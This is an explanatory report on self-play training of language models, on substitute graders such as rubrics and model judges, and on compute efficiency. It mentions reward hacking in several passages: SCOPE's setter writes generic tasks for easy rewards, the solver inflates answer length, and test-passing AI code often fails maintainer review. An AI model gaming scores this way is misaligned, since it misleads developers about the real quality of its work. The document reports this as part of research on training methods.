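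- The benchmark by which success was judged. People designed τ²-Bench and BFCL, and human annotators scored the phone tasks. Wang and colleagues could tell that training on 10 applications had harmed their model only because they had outside tests to compare it on.

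## Can a model improve by setting itself problems, and where does that stop?

When a strong model writes tasks for a weaker one, usually only the weaker model learns. A laboratory whose best model has no stronger teacher could instead train one model to both write and solve problems, so that the problems get harder as the model improves. This method, called self-play, is the most direct way to stop relying on people for training tasks, and it has already succeeded in board games.

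### What AlphaZero had

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules, without studying human games, and beat the strongest existing programs at each. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. Before each move, a search procedure used those suggestions to explore hundreds of possible continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the result of the game, which improved the next search.

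AlphaZero trained by playing against a copy of itself. The rules of the game determined who won, so every game was graded correctly. The two players were evenly matched at every skill level, so AlphaZero always had games that it could win but might lose.

Language models have neither advantage. No fixed rules determine whether a merger review is good, and exam questions don't get harder as the student improves. In language-model self-play, the model has to learn to set problems of the right difficulty, and there has to be a way to tell which answers are right.

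### Setter, solver and grader

In each round, a setter writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and a grader scores the attempts. The solver learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the setter is rewarded for writing problems of useful difficulty.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model plays both roles, the problems are about short programs, and the grader is software that runs Python. Suppose the setter writes a program that adds up the numbers in a list, counting repeated numbers only once, and chooses the list 3, 5, 3, 8 as input. The solver has to work out what the program returns without running it. The software runs the program and gets 16. The setter doesn't have to supply the answer, so it can pose problems that it would get wrong itself.

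The setter gets no reward if the solver always fails or always succeeds. Otherwise, the setter's reward is 1 minus the share of correct attempts. If three of ten attempts are correct, the reward is 0.7.

R-Zero, another influential system, trains two copies of a model, one as setter and one as solver. It has no outside grader. The solver's most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. If *p* is the share of attempts that give this answer, the setter's reward is as follows, in the form given by *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026):

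reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. R-Zero also penalises repetitive questions.

| Attempts out of 10 | Absolute Zero reward if this many are correct | R-Zero reward if this many give the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of grader matters more than the shape of the reward. Suppose the other seven attempts in the example fail to remove the second 3 and answer 19. Absolute Zero would reinforce the three correct attempts. R-Zero would use 19 as the label, give the setter a reward of 0.6, and train the solver to repeat the mistake. R-Zero also can't distinguish a hard question from a badly worded one, because both split the vote.

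### How self-set problems compare with human ones

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) tries to get more out of each problem. It gives a model only the names of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question, an answer and the reasoning behind the answer. It then answers the question again without seeing its earlier work, and answers a paraphrase of it. The method discards the question if either answer differs from the original. It also discards questions that the model already answers consistently.

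Training uses two versions of the model. The student is given only the question and writes a response. The teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's recent ones, is also given the prepared answer and reasoning. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The prepared material has the same role as search in AlphaZero, because it makes the teacher temporarily better than the student.

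Sick and colleagues tested two small Gemma 4 models on exam questions, science, common sense and, when the models could reason before answering, school mathematics. These are the average scores:

| Training | E2B, direct answers | E2B, with reasoning | E4B, direct answers | E4B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 71.3 |
| R-Zero | 41.8 | 61.6 | 47.0 | 72.9 |
| On-Policy Self-Training | 45.6 | 63.0 | 52.2 | 76.0 |
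| Self-distillation on human-curated questions and answers | 46.6 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 75.3 |

Training on self-set problems worked slightly worse than training on human-curated ones when the models answered directly, and slightly better when they could reason first. That is a strong result for a method with no outside grader, but people chose the topics to match the benchmarks, so the model didn't have to identify what it needed to practise. The effects on untargeted subjects were also inconsistent. The smaller model's score on competition mathematics rose from 56.5 to 64.1 with one mixture of topics and fell to 48.0 with another.

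In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write complete environments instead of single questions. Each environment is a Python program that presents a situation, responds to the solver's actions and awards a score. The setter also writes a hint, and its reward is the solver's average score with the hint minus the average without it. If the solver succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, the setter's reward is 0.5. The setter gets no reward for an impossible environment, because the hint doesn't help, or for a trivial one, because the solver doesn't need the hint.

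This rule is better than rewarding disagreement, but it can't guarantee useful games by itself. A game whose answer is an unguessable password, revealed in the hint, would earn the full reward but teach the solver nothing.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best method that used a fixed set of environments, across eight mathematics, science, code and reasoning benchmarks not used in training. One of the competing methods used RLVE, a collection of 400 hand-built environments. SPADE also raised the score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of tool use, by 13.9 points.

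Liu and colleagues gave SPADE's setter documents sampled from a large collection of training text and a memory of its earlier environments, and found both critical to success. They argue that without such material, a model can't pose challenges beyond what it already knows and tends to amplify its own errors. SPADE therefore doesn't need people to write tasks, but it still depends on text written mostly by people.

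### Drawn out or newly learned?

The dispute over whether RLVR adds skills applies to self-play too. The results of On-Policy Self-Training mostly suggest that models learn to use their existing knowledge better. Without reasoning, the smaller model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 37.5 to 47.7. But the same model scored 69.9 before training if it could reason first, so it could already work out most of the answers it gained. With reasoning, training raised its score only to 71.1. Sick and colleagues write that the method "can only amplify existing knowledge".

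Sick and colleagues also tested whether the answers need to be correct. With the quality filters off, the trained model scored 42.7 on MMLU, up from 37.5 before training. When they replaced three-quarters of the prepared answers with wrong ones, it still scored 40.8. In a separate run with the filters on, a model trained without any prepared answers or reasoning scored 40.6. So the method tolerates wrong answers well, but the remaining gain probably has little to do with the answers. They think the gain without prepared answers or reasoning comes from imitating the averaged teacher.

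R-Zero and Absolute Zero start from base models, which often have abilities that they use unreliably. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on school mathematics from 72.4% to 90.1%, but raised its average on four benchmarks of harder general reasoning only from 27.8% to 31.9%. A model that had to learn school mathematics from scratch would be unlikely to improve that much by voting on its own answers, so most of the gain probably came from more reliable use of abilities the model already had.

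Conventional training can also draw out these abilities, sometimes better. In tests reported in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), Absolute Zero's published model scored 84.0% on school mathematics and 5.1% on a set of logic puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the same family, scored 90.2% and 18.1% after its developer's ordinary training. Qi and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't controlled, because the two models had different training data and methods. Still, it suggests that self-play shouldn't be judged only by its improvement over a base model.

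AlphaZero shows that self-play can also teach something new. Its network began with random parameters, so all of its skill came from training.

### Starting from random parameters

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment with sequence prediction. They started with two randomly initialised models and trained them without human text, images or sound. One model, the generator, writes programs in a language much like the eight-command Brainfuck. Each program produces a string of bytes, and the other, the learner, is trained to predict the next byte. Every possible program runs and eventually stops, so no computation is wasted on syntax errors.

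Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward output that extends what the learner has been learning:

reward = |∇*L* · *P*(θ_past − θ_now)|

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, which shows how the learner's parameters would have to change to predict this output better. The term in brackets is the difference between the learner's parameters halfway through the training so far and its parameters now, and *P* rescales each parameter's contribution. The reward is large when the gradient and this difference point in similar directions. It is small for output the learner has mastered, because the gradient is near zero, and for random output, because the gradient points in no consistent direction.

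By round 512, the generator had found programs for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. More importantly, the learner got steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, although it had never trained on any. It also learned to infer simple procedures, such as reversing a string, from examples with close to 100% accuracy.

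This improvement can't come from drawing out human knowledge in a base model, because there was no base model. The learner must have acquired general prediction skills, such as detecting repetition and nested structure. Training on random programs from the same language helped much less, so it mattered which programs the generator produced. Self-play did better than a hand-designed artificial grammar on images, music and speech, but worse on text and code.

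The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Cowsik and colleagues also used prediction scores on web text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate, so the procedure still relied partly on natural data. Predicting text better is also very different from answering questions. The experiment shows that a model can learn widely useful structure from problems it sets itself, but not how much a system already trained on trillions of tokens would gain from the same practice.

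### Judging and solving

A model can learn from its own verdicts only if it judges answers better than it produces them. The difference is often called the generation–verification gap, and one way to measure it is:

gap = share of correct answers among those the model accepts − share of correct answers among all it produces

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It then grades its own answers, accepting 32 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, a gap of 24 percentage points. Training on the accepted answers could raise the model's accuracy to about 64%.

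A second round might add nothing. If the model's verdict on each answer never changes, the solver eventually learns to produce only answers the grader accepts, of which 64% are right and 36% are wrong. The grader then accepts every answer, so the gap is zero and the model can't recognise the remaining errors.

In practice, judgement can improve along with the solver. Qi and colleagues found that a model became a better judge after one round of training on its own verdicts, so progress needn't end that abruptly. But nothing in the loop guarantees that judgement will keep up with the solver. An exact outside grader avoids this particular limit because it still rejects wrong answers that the model would accept.

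Majority voting, which R-Zero uses, has a sharper threshold. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the solver casts nine independent votes. The label is correct if at least five votes are correct.

| Chance that one vote is correct | Chance that the label is correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 98% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 27% |

When a question has two possible answers, majority voting gives more accurate labels than a single attempt if the solver is usually right, but less accurate ones if it is usually wrong. If the solver gets a question right 40% of the time, the voted label is wrong in 73% of cases, and training on a wrong label pushes the solver towards the wrong answer. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common. If the solver has a systematic misunderstanding, taking more votes only makes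 the wrong label more likely.

A setter that succeeds in raising the difficulty can make the loop's own training data worse. As the solver in R-Zero improves, the setter generates harder questions, and the majority answer is wrong on more of them. In the original R-Zero experiments, the share of correct labels, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

Wei and colleagues reduce the damage by checking the second most common answer too. If 50% of attempts give one answer and 45% give another, another set of attempts could easily reverse the order, so their system discards the question. If the second answer has only 15%, the system keeps the question. This removes unstable labels, but a wrong answer that the model gives consistently still passes the filter.

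### Self-generated labels against true answers

Qi and colleagues measured how much worse a loop performs when it relies on the model's own judgement, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knaves". Ben can't be a knight, because his statement would then be false. So he is a knave and his statement is false, which means they aren't both knaves and Ann is a knight. Each puzzle in the study has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

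A model received puzzles without answers, wrote solutions and judged each solution several times. Training then favoured the solutions it had judged correct over those it had judged incorrect. Another copy was trained the same way, but its solutions were graded against the true answers. Both copies received their puzzles from outside, so the experiment isolates the effect of the grader and doesn't test a model's ability to set problems.

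The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. They tested it on puzzles with up to eight people. Before training, it solved 31.0%.

| Grader for the easier puzzles | Grader for the harder puzzles | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | 44.8% |
| True answers | The model | 48.0% |
| The model | True answers | 53.3% |
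| True answers | True answers | 53.3% |

The model's own judgement produced well over half of the available gain. Once the model had true answers to the harder puzzles, adding true answers to the easier ones made no difference. If this holds elsewhere, developers could reserve expert checking for the hardest problems, although those are also the most expensive to check.

Larger models depended less on being given true answers. In a single round of training on the easier puzzles, the researchers also let the model revise its solutions in response to its own feedback. The 12B model improved from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. The 4B model reached 42.2%, compared with 46.6% with true answers. The 1B model often changed correct solutions into incorrect ones and gained nothing, although true answers raised its score from 7.8% to 12.5%.

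The trend is encouraging for self-improvement, since today's leading models are far more capable than any of these. But the 12B result is easy to overstate, because true answers improved that model by only 6.1 points, which left little room for a difference to appear.

Qi and colleagues found that even in the successful runs, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed. The models mostly became more consistent at solving puzzles they could already solve in some attempts. Gains outside the puzzles were small. After 20,000 training questions without reliable automatic answers, the 4B model's score on a mathematics test rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its score on school mathematics stayed at about 89%.

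These results apply to a loop in which the model has no tools or outside checks. Absolute Zero uses Python as an outside check, and a proof checker could serve the same purpose. Poor self-judgement is therefore no barrier in subjects where software can check the answer. Most office work has no such software, and a later section ("What replaces a test where answers cannot be checked automatically?") covers the substitutes.

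### Running out of different problems

Even with a perfect grader, the setter may stop finding useful problems. It can keep earning rewards by writing variations on a moderately difficult problem. Wei and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions grew longer from round to round. In their example, the setter added story to a question but no new mathematical constraint.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models for 1,000 questions each and measured the variety of each set with a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. When the models were given no examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and two other models scored lower. A set of only 175 existing tasks scored 20.0.

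When the researchers used the whole set of tasks as examples to start from, the variety score of the generated questions rose to 29.1, higher than the set's own. Models can evidently extend a varied collection, but they produce a much narrower one on their own. The score measures variety in meaning, not usefulness, so some of the extra kinds of question may teach nothing.

Yu and colleagues also trained two mathematics models over successive rounds on labels the models had produced themselves. By the third round, the average score of the 1.5B model had risen from 37.1 to 40.3, and that of the 7B model from 45.3 to 50.6. Later rounds added little or lowered the scores, which Yu and colleagues attribute to errors building up in the labels. Each round reused data selected earlier, so an early mistake could affect many later rounds. A system that writes new problems every round might therefore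 keep improving for longer.

DiagEvo, a system built by Wei and colleagues, tries to keep the problems useful by recording why the solver fails. A separate model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer and finds where their reasoning first differs. If the solver often fails to check whether a value is allowed in an equation, for instance, the setter writes new questions that require this check. Once the solver answers them consistently, the system marks the weakness as mastered and turns to others.

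| Average over nine benchmarks | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | 47.9% | 53.8% |
| DARC, which uses outside documents | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| DiagEvo | 53.5% | 57.4% |

So part of the plateau comes from practising the wrong things, and choosing better ones can delay it. But DiagEvo isn't a closed loop either, because the model that diagnoses mistakes comes from outside and has already had instruction training. It may therefore add knowledge that the solver lacks. Replacing this 4-billion-parameter model with a 235-billion-parameter one added less than a point, which suggests that its knowledge isn't the main source of the gain.

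### Can a closed loop create information?

One argument holds that self-play must fail in the end because a model can't tell itself anything it doesn't already know. Information theory has a precise version of this claim. Let *W* be the facts about the world, *M* the model now, and *M*′ the model after training on its own output. If training uses nothing else except random numbers, then

*I*(*W*; *M*′) ≤ *I*(*W*; *M*)

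where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Processing can preserve or lose information about the world, but can't add any.

The inequality is correct, but it would also seem to rule out AlphaZero. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and already determine the best move in every position, so in this sense AlphaZero's training added no information about chess. Yet it turned a program that played at random into one that beat every rival. The inequality doesn't account for limits on computation. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules and would learn nothing new from the trained network, but anyone with limited computing power would learn a great deal from it. Cowsik and colleagues make this point about AlphaZero, whose network stores the results of a huge amount of computation so that nobody has to repeat it.

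The number 8,051, for example, determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them takes work. A setter can choose two primes, multiply them and give the product to the solver to factor. The setter doesn't need to be able to factor large numbers, because it starts with the answer, and multiplying the solver's factors checks them exactly. A model could practise on millions of such problems and get much better at factoring without being given any new facts. Much of mathematics and programming is similar, because the axioms or the code determine the answer and the hard part is finding it.

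A model can't work out a fact that its data doesn't determine, however much computing it uses. Suppose two companies use the same accounting software, but one requires the finance director to approve any claim over $500 and the other leaves approval to the head of department. A model that has read neither company's policy can practise both procedures perfectly, but it can't tell from that practice which one a given company uses. It has to read the policy, ask someone, or submit a claim and see who has to approve it.

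Cowsik and colleagues build this distinction into a formula for prediction error:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*_c^β + *C*/*D*_u^γ

*N* is the size of the model. *D*_c is the amount of data about contingent facts, those that could have been otherwise, and *D*_u is the amount of data about universal structure, such as repetition and nesting. The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase *D*_u as long as computing power is available. It leaves *D*_c unchanged, so the error can't fall below the level set by the third term. The formula is a proposed explanation that fits the experiments, but nobody has yet measured the two kinds of data separately in a large model.

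An outside check can give a model facts it could not work out by reasoning alone, as well as show whether its answers are right. Induction Labs, a start-up, let a model choose what to explore in a computer terminal, a text interface for running commands. The company used the results to train a world model, which predicts the terminal's output. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that this world model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark that was not used in training. The method reached up to five times more diverse situations, and that stage of training used no human-supervised data.

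GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, so its loss to a specialist shows little about how much the self-chosen exploration contributed. Comparing the specialist with the same model trained on randomly chosen commands would be more informative. But the terminal does provide information that a model alone can't. Its output corrects the model's wrong guesses about what a command does, and may contain facts that no one has written down.

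How far a model can improve through self-play without people therefore depends on how quickly and cheaply it can run experiments. A command in a terminal returns a result in a fraction of a second, so a model can run millions of experiments there. A trial of a new drug takes years, and a model can't learn the result in advance from practice problems.

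## What replaces a test where answers cannot be checked automatically?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and Reflection's model Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. At five minutes each, grading them by hand would take over 8 million hours, or about 4,000 people working full time for a year. Only software can grade on that scale, which is why reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a reference answer or a unit test can show whether an attempt succeeded. For other work, developers need another automatic source of scores.

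### Checkable and repeatable

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that a checkable result isn't enough for models to improve quickly at a task. The task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can make a great many attempts in parallel, each from an identical starting point. This is his explanation for why models had improved more slowly at operating websites than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a code repository, but they can't all practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them.

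| Work | Can software check the result? | Can a model repeat it cheaply from the same start? |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes |
| A web purchase | Yes, from the order record | Only in a copy of the site |
| A legal brief | No | The drafting, but not the court's decision |
| A year-long research project | Only some of its claims | No |

The obstacle for web purchases is engineering. Patel expects rapid progress once models can build faithful copies of websites, and GPT-5 already builds rough ones for under a dollar each.

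Training on legal briefs is harder. A model can write a thousand drafts in an afternoon, but a court rules on only one, months later. The ruling also depends on the facts and the judge, so it reveals little about which parts of the brief helped. Training on year-long research projects is harder still. A group of 16 attempts, the group size used to train DeepSeek-R1, would take 16 years of work in total and produce a single update to the model.

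Patel's evidence from websites is not conclusive. He notes that models are also trained on less high-quality visual data and that video quickly fills their working memory, and either could explain the slow progress. But the training method also requires repetition, because group scoring identifies useful steps only over many attempts.

A substitute grader can help with both conditions. A model that scores briefs in seconds can replace both the missing answer key and the slow court. The risk is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without writing better briefs. Feedback from real customers would be harder to game, but it is slow. A later section ("Would an automated laboratory master work outside its own field?") discusses customer feedback.

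### Rubrics

A rubric divides a vague question, such as whether a brief is good, into narrower ones. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, give the usual formula:

score = (*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Each *b* is 1 if a judge model marks a criterion as met and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a legal brief gives 3 points for citing the controlling precedent, 2 for answering the other side's best argument and 1 for keeping to the page limit. A draft that meets the first and last criteria scores 4/6, or 0.67.

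A brief could meet all three criteria and still be unpersuasive, because a rubric measures only what its author thought to include. The judge can also misapply the rubric. Kwan and colleagues had to add a penalty for length because, they note, judges tend to give longer answers higher scores.

### The probability of a reference answer

Sometimes an expert has written a correct answer, but software can't check whether a differently worded answer means the same thing. If the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", an exact-match grader rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic".

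Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the model's own probabilities instead. The model attempts the question several times, and each attempt contains some reasoning *s* followed by an answer. The score of an answer *a*, given a reference answer *a*\*, is:

score = Σ *P*(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*a*\* | *s*) / Σ *P*(*a* | *s*)

The sums run over all the attempts. The score is the average probability of the reference answer, and it gives most weight to the reasoning most likely to lead to the answer being scored. Here is an example with invented probabilities for three attempts:

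| Reasoning | "No" (reference) | "Quantum physics is not deterministic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Second attempt | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Third attempt, which goes wrong | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The full sentence scores (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.02) / 0.61 = 0.54. "Yes" scores only 0.04, because the reasoning that leads to it rarely leads to "No".

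Xiao and colleagues describe a case from training in which the model had to count the positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 that end in 3. The correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, while the wrong answers 13 and 94 scored 0.313 and 0.00004. The answer 13 received partial credit because the reasoning that led to it also made 14 fairly likely, as it would if the model had miscounted by one at the end. Xiao and colleagues attribute this credit to 13 being close to 14, but the formula does not measure the distance between answers. Such partial credit can help a model learn, although it also rewards a wrong answer.

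When Xiao and colleagues trained two small models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics, this grader gave better average results than exact matching, handwritten rules or a separate model trained to check answers. The tests were mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, which all have a right answer. The method therefore helps when one correct answer can take many forms, but it is unlikely to help when there are many different good answers. If a model gave each token of a 1,000-token reference brief a probability of 50%, the probability of the whole brief would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, so every attempt would score practically zero, including an excellent brief that argued the case differently.

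### General-purpose judges

A general-purpose judge needs no reference answer. The simplest kind is a model that reads an attempt and writes a score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that such judges gave the two attempts being compared the same score 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done in a computer terminal.

Kwok and colleagues' remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigns to it. Suppose a judge scores two attempts on a scale of 1 to 20. It gives a score of 15 a probability of 60% for both attempts, but puts the remaining 40% on 18 for the first and on 8 for the second. If only the most likely score counted, both attempts would get 15. The weighted averages are 16.2 and 12.2, so the first attempt ranks higher. The researchers also repeat the judgement and average the scores over several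 criteria.

They tested this on pairs of attempts where one succeeded and the other failed. Finer scoring raised the share of pairs the judge ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%, and using three criteria together raised it to 78.3%. Guessing would get 50%, so the judge was useful, but it misranked more than one pair in five. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

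Using the scores as an extra training signal made learning about 1.1 times as efficient in mathematics and 1.8 times as efficient on simulated robot tasks. Both fields already have automatic checks. Terminal-Bench has them too, which is why Kwok and colleagues could measure the judge's accuracy. Measuring the accuracy of an AI judge of legal briefs would require asking lawyers. As with majority voting, repeating the judgement doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as favouring confident writing.

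There is some direct evidence on how well models judge answers when no test exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models score philosophical arguments as part of the tests behind *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The models did worse than people, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

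### Self-play without right answers

Kwan and colleagues combined rubrics with self-play. Their system, SCOPE, starts with three copies of one model. One copy, the setter, reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as producing a plan, a summary or a piece of writing. The judge, which stays fixed during training, reads the article and writes a rubric for the task. The solver doesn't receive the article and has to search for the information it needs. This gives the judge an advantage over the solver, even though both started as the same model.

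As in R-Zero, the setter's reward is highest when the solver's average score is one half. Kwan and colleagues compared SCOPE with ordinary reinforcement learning on about 9,000 curated prompts, using the same judge model for both:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Average of eight open-ended benchmarks* | | | |
| None | 24.4 | 37.7 | 30.7 |
| Curated prompts | 33.4 | 41.5 | 39.0 |
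| SCOPE | 34.8 | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| *Creative writing only* | | | |
| None | 8.5 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| Curated prompts | 11.9 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| SCOPE | 13.9 | 28.4 | 18.7 |

On average, the self-set tasks worked about as well as the curated ones. In creative writing they worked better for all three models, while the curated prompts made two of the models worse. But more than half of the curated prompts came from collections of search and scholarly questions, whereas SCOPE's setter also produced writing tasks. The range of tasks may therefore explain the difference better than who wrote them. GPT-5.4 mini assigned the scores, and human readers may judge fiction differently.

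The results on short factual questions are more convincing because those questions have known answers. SCOPE never trained on such questions, but it raised the three models' average scores by 7.8 to 13.8 points, slightly more than the curated prompts did. Much of this gain probably comes from better searching.

SCOPE also needed safeguards against reward hacking by both models it trained. Without a check that each task related to its article, the setter wrote generic tasks that earned easy rewards. Without the length penalty, the solver's answers kept getting longer. Kwan and colleagues found that the system's main weakness was the quality of the rubrics the judge wrote, rather than how well the judge applied them.

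### When passing work isn't good enough

Even in programming, where tests exist, work can score well and still be poor. In August 2025, METR published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged into the project as it stood. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

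This was an early measurement with a tiny sample. If half of all passing work were good enough, four failures in a row would happen one time in 16. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers. They estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each passing submission, while the original tasks had taken 1.3 hours on average, so the model's work still had some value.

In a larger study by METR (2026), *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, four real maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from three projects, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so human judgement is evidently a noisy standard too. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written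 changes that passed the tests. Some had only poor style, but others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem.

The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that projects accept agents' changes when the agents respond to reviewers' comments and revise their work. Responding to review makes the agents more useful, but it requires a person to judge each change.

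OpenAI points out that tests can also reject good work, because programmers often write them to check one specific change. METR looked for this error in its sample and found it in only one of 27 issues.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers turned their own standards into tests and rubrics (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A submission that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero.

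One task asks for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The output is the same for now, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainers had decided that code with this flaw should not be accepted.

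Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These are weighted rubric scores, not the share of work that maintainers would merge. Cognition deliberately made the tasks hard, but the instructions include each project's rules for testing and style, so not knowing those rules can't be the only reason agents scored low. Tests that accept working code don't reliably teach a model to write code that others can maintain.

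METR suggested in 2025 that this gap might close if model judges could provide good training scores for such qualities. FrontierCode shows that a model can apply some of a maintainer's standards once the maintainer has written them down.

### Where the human judgement goes

Each substitute removes some human work and still depends on people elsewhere:

| Substitute | Human work it removes | Human judgement it still needs |
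|---|---|---|
| Expert-written rubric | Grading every attempt | Criteria for every task, and checks that a model can't cheat them |
| Probability of a reference answer | Rules for matching different wordings | A correct answer to every question |
| General-purpose judge | Answers and rubrics for each task | General criteria, and the human writing and preferences that trained the judge |
| SCOPE | Prompts and rubrics | Source articles, a choice of task types, and the judge's earlier training |

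How much human time a rubric saves depends on how many attempts it scores. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. With the 320 attempts per task in Erdil and colleagues' forecast, 40 hours comes to seven and a half minutes per attempt, and a maintainer may need no longer than that to review a small change by hand. Training tasks usually take far less time to write than FrontierCode's. A task that took an expert five hours to write would need less than a minute of human work per attempt, but its rubric would probably miss more.

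Model-written rubrics would save much more, if they were good enough. SCOPE's results suggest that small models apply rubrics better than they write them. Much stronger models also struggle to design new measures of quality. In November 2026, METR tested whether models could design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. An evaluation that teaches researchers something about the best models has to meet a higher standard than a practice task, so models may be able to write routine rubrics long before they can decide how to measure good research.

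## How much of AI progress has come from better data?

Every year, developers have needed less computing to train a model of a given ability. Forecasts of automated AI research usually assume that AI systems could continue this trend or speed it up. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt gave a median forecast of four or five years' worth of progress in a single year, once AI systems match the best human experts at AI research.

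He and Dwarkesh Patel worked through what such a jump would have required in the past. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications). Greenblatt thinks that Anthropic's Mythos took a little over 1,000 times as many. To build a model like Mythos with only as much computation as GPT-3 used, researchers would have to make up the whole difference with better methods and better data. If most past efficiency gains came from selecting the best of a finite stock of human writing, automated researchers may be unable to find many more.

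### Compute multipliers

Researchers express these savings as compute multipliers. If an old method needs *C* operations to reach some score and a new method needs *C*/*f*, the new method has a multiplier of *f*. Suppose a model needs 10¹⁹ operations to answer 60% of a set of exam questions, and better-filtered text reduces this to 2.5 × 10¹⁸. The filter then has a multiplier of 4.

Epoch AI's review of software progress collects published estimates for language models, with error bars from about 1.1× to 300× per year. The reviewer's best guess is 10× per year when all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The range is wide partly because developers often keep their computing budgets secret, and because models reach top scores on most benchmarks too quickly for anyone to track a long trend.

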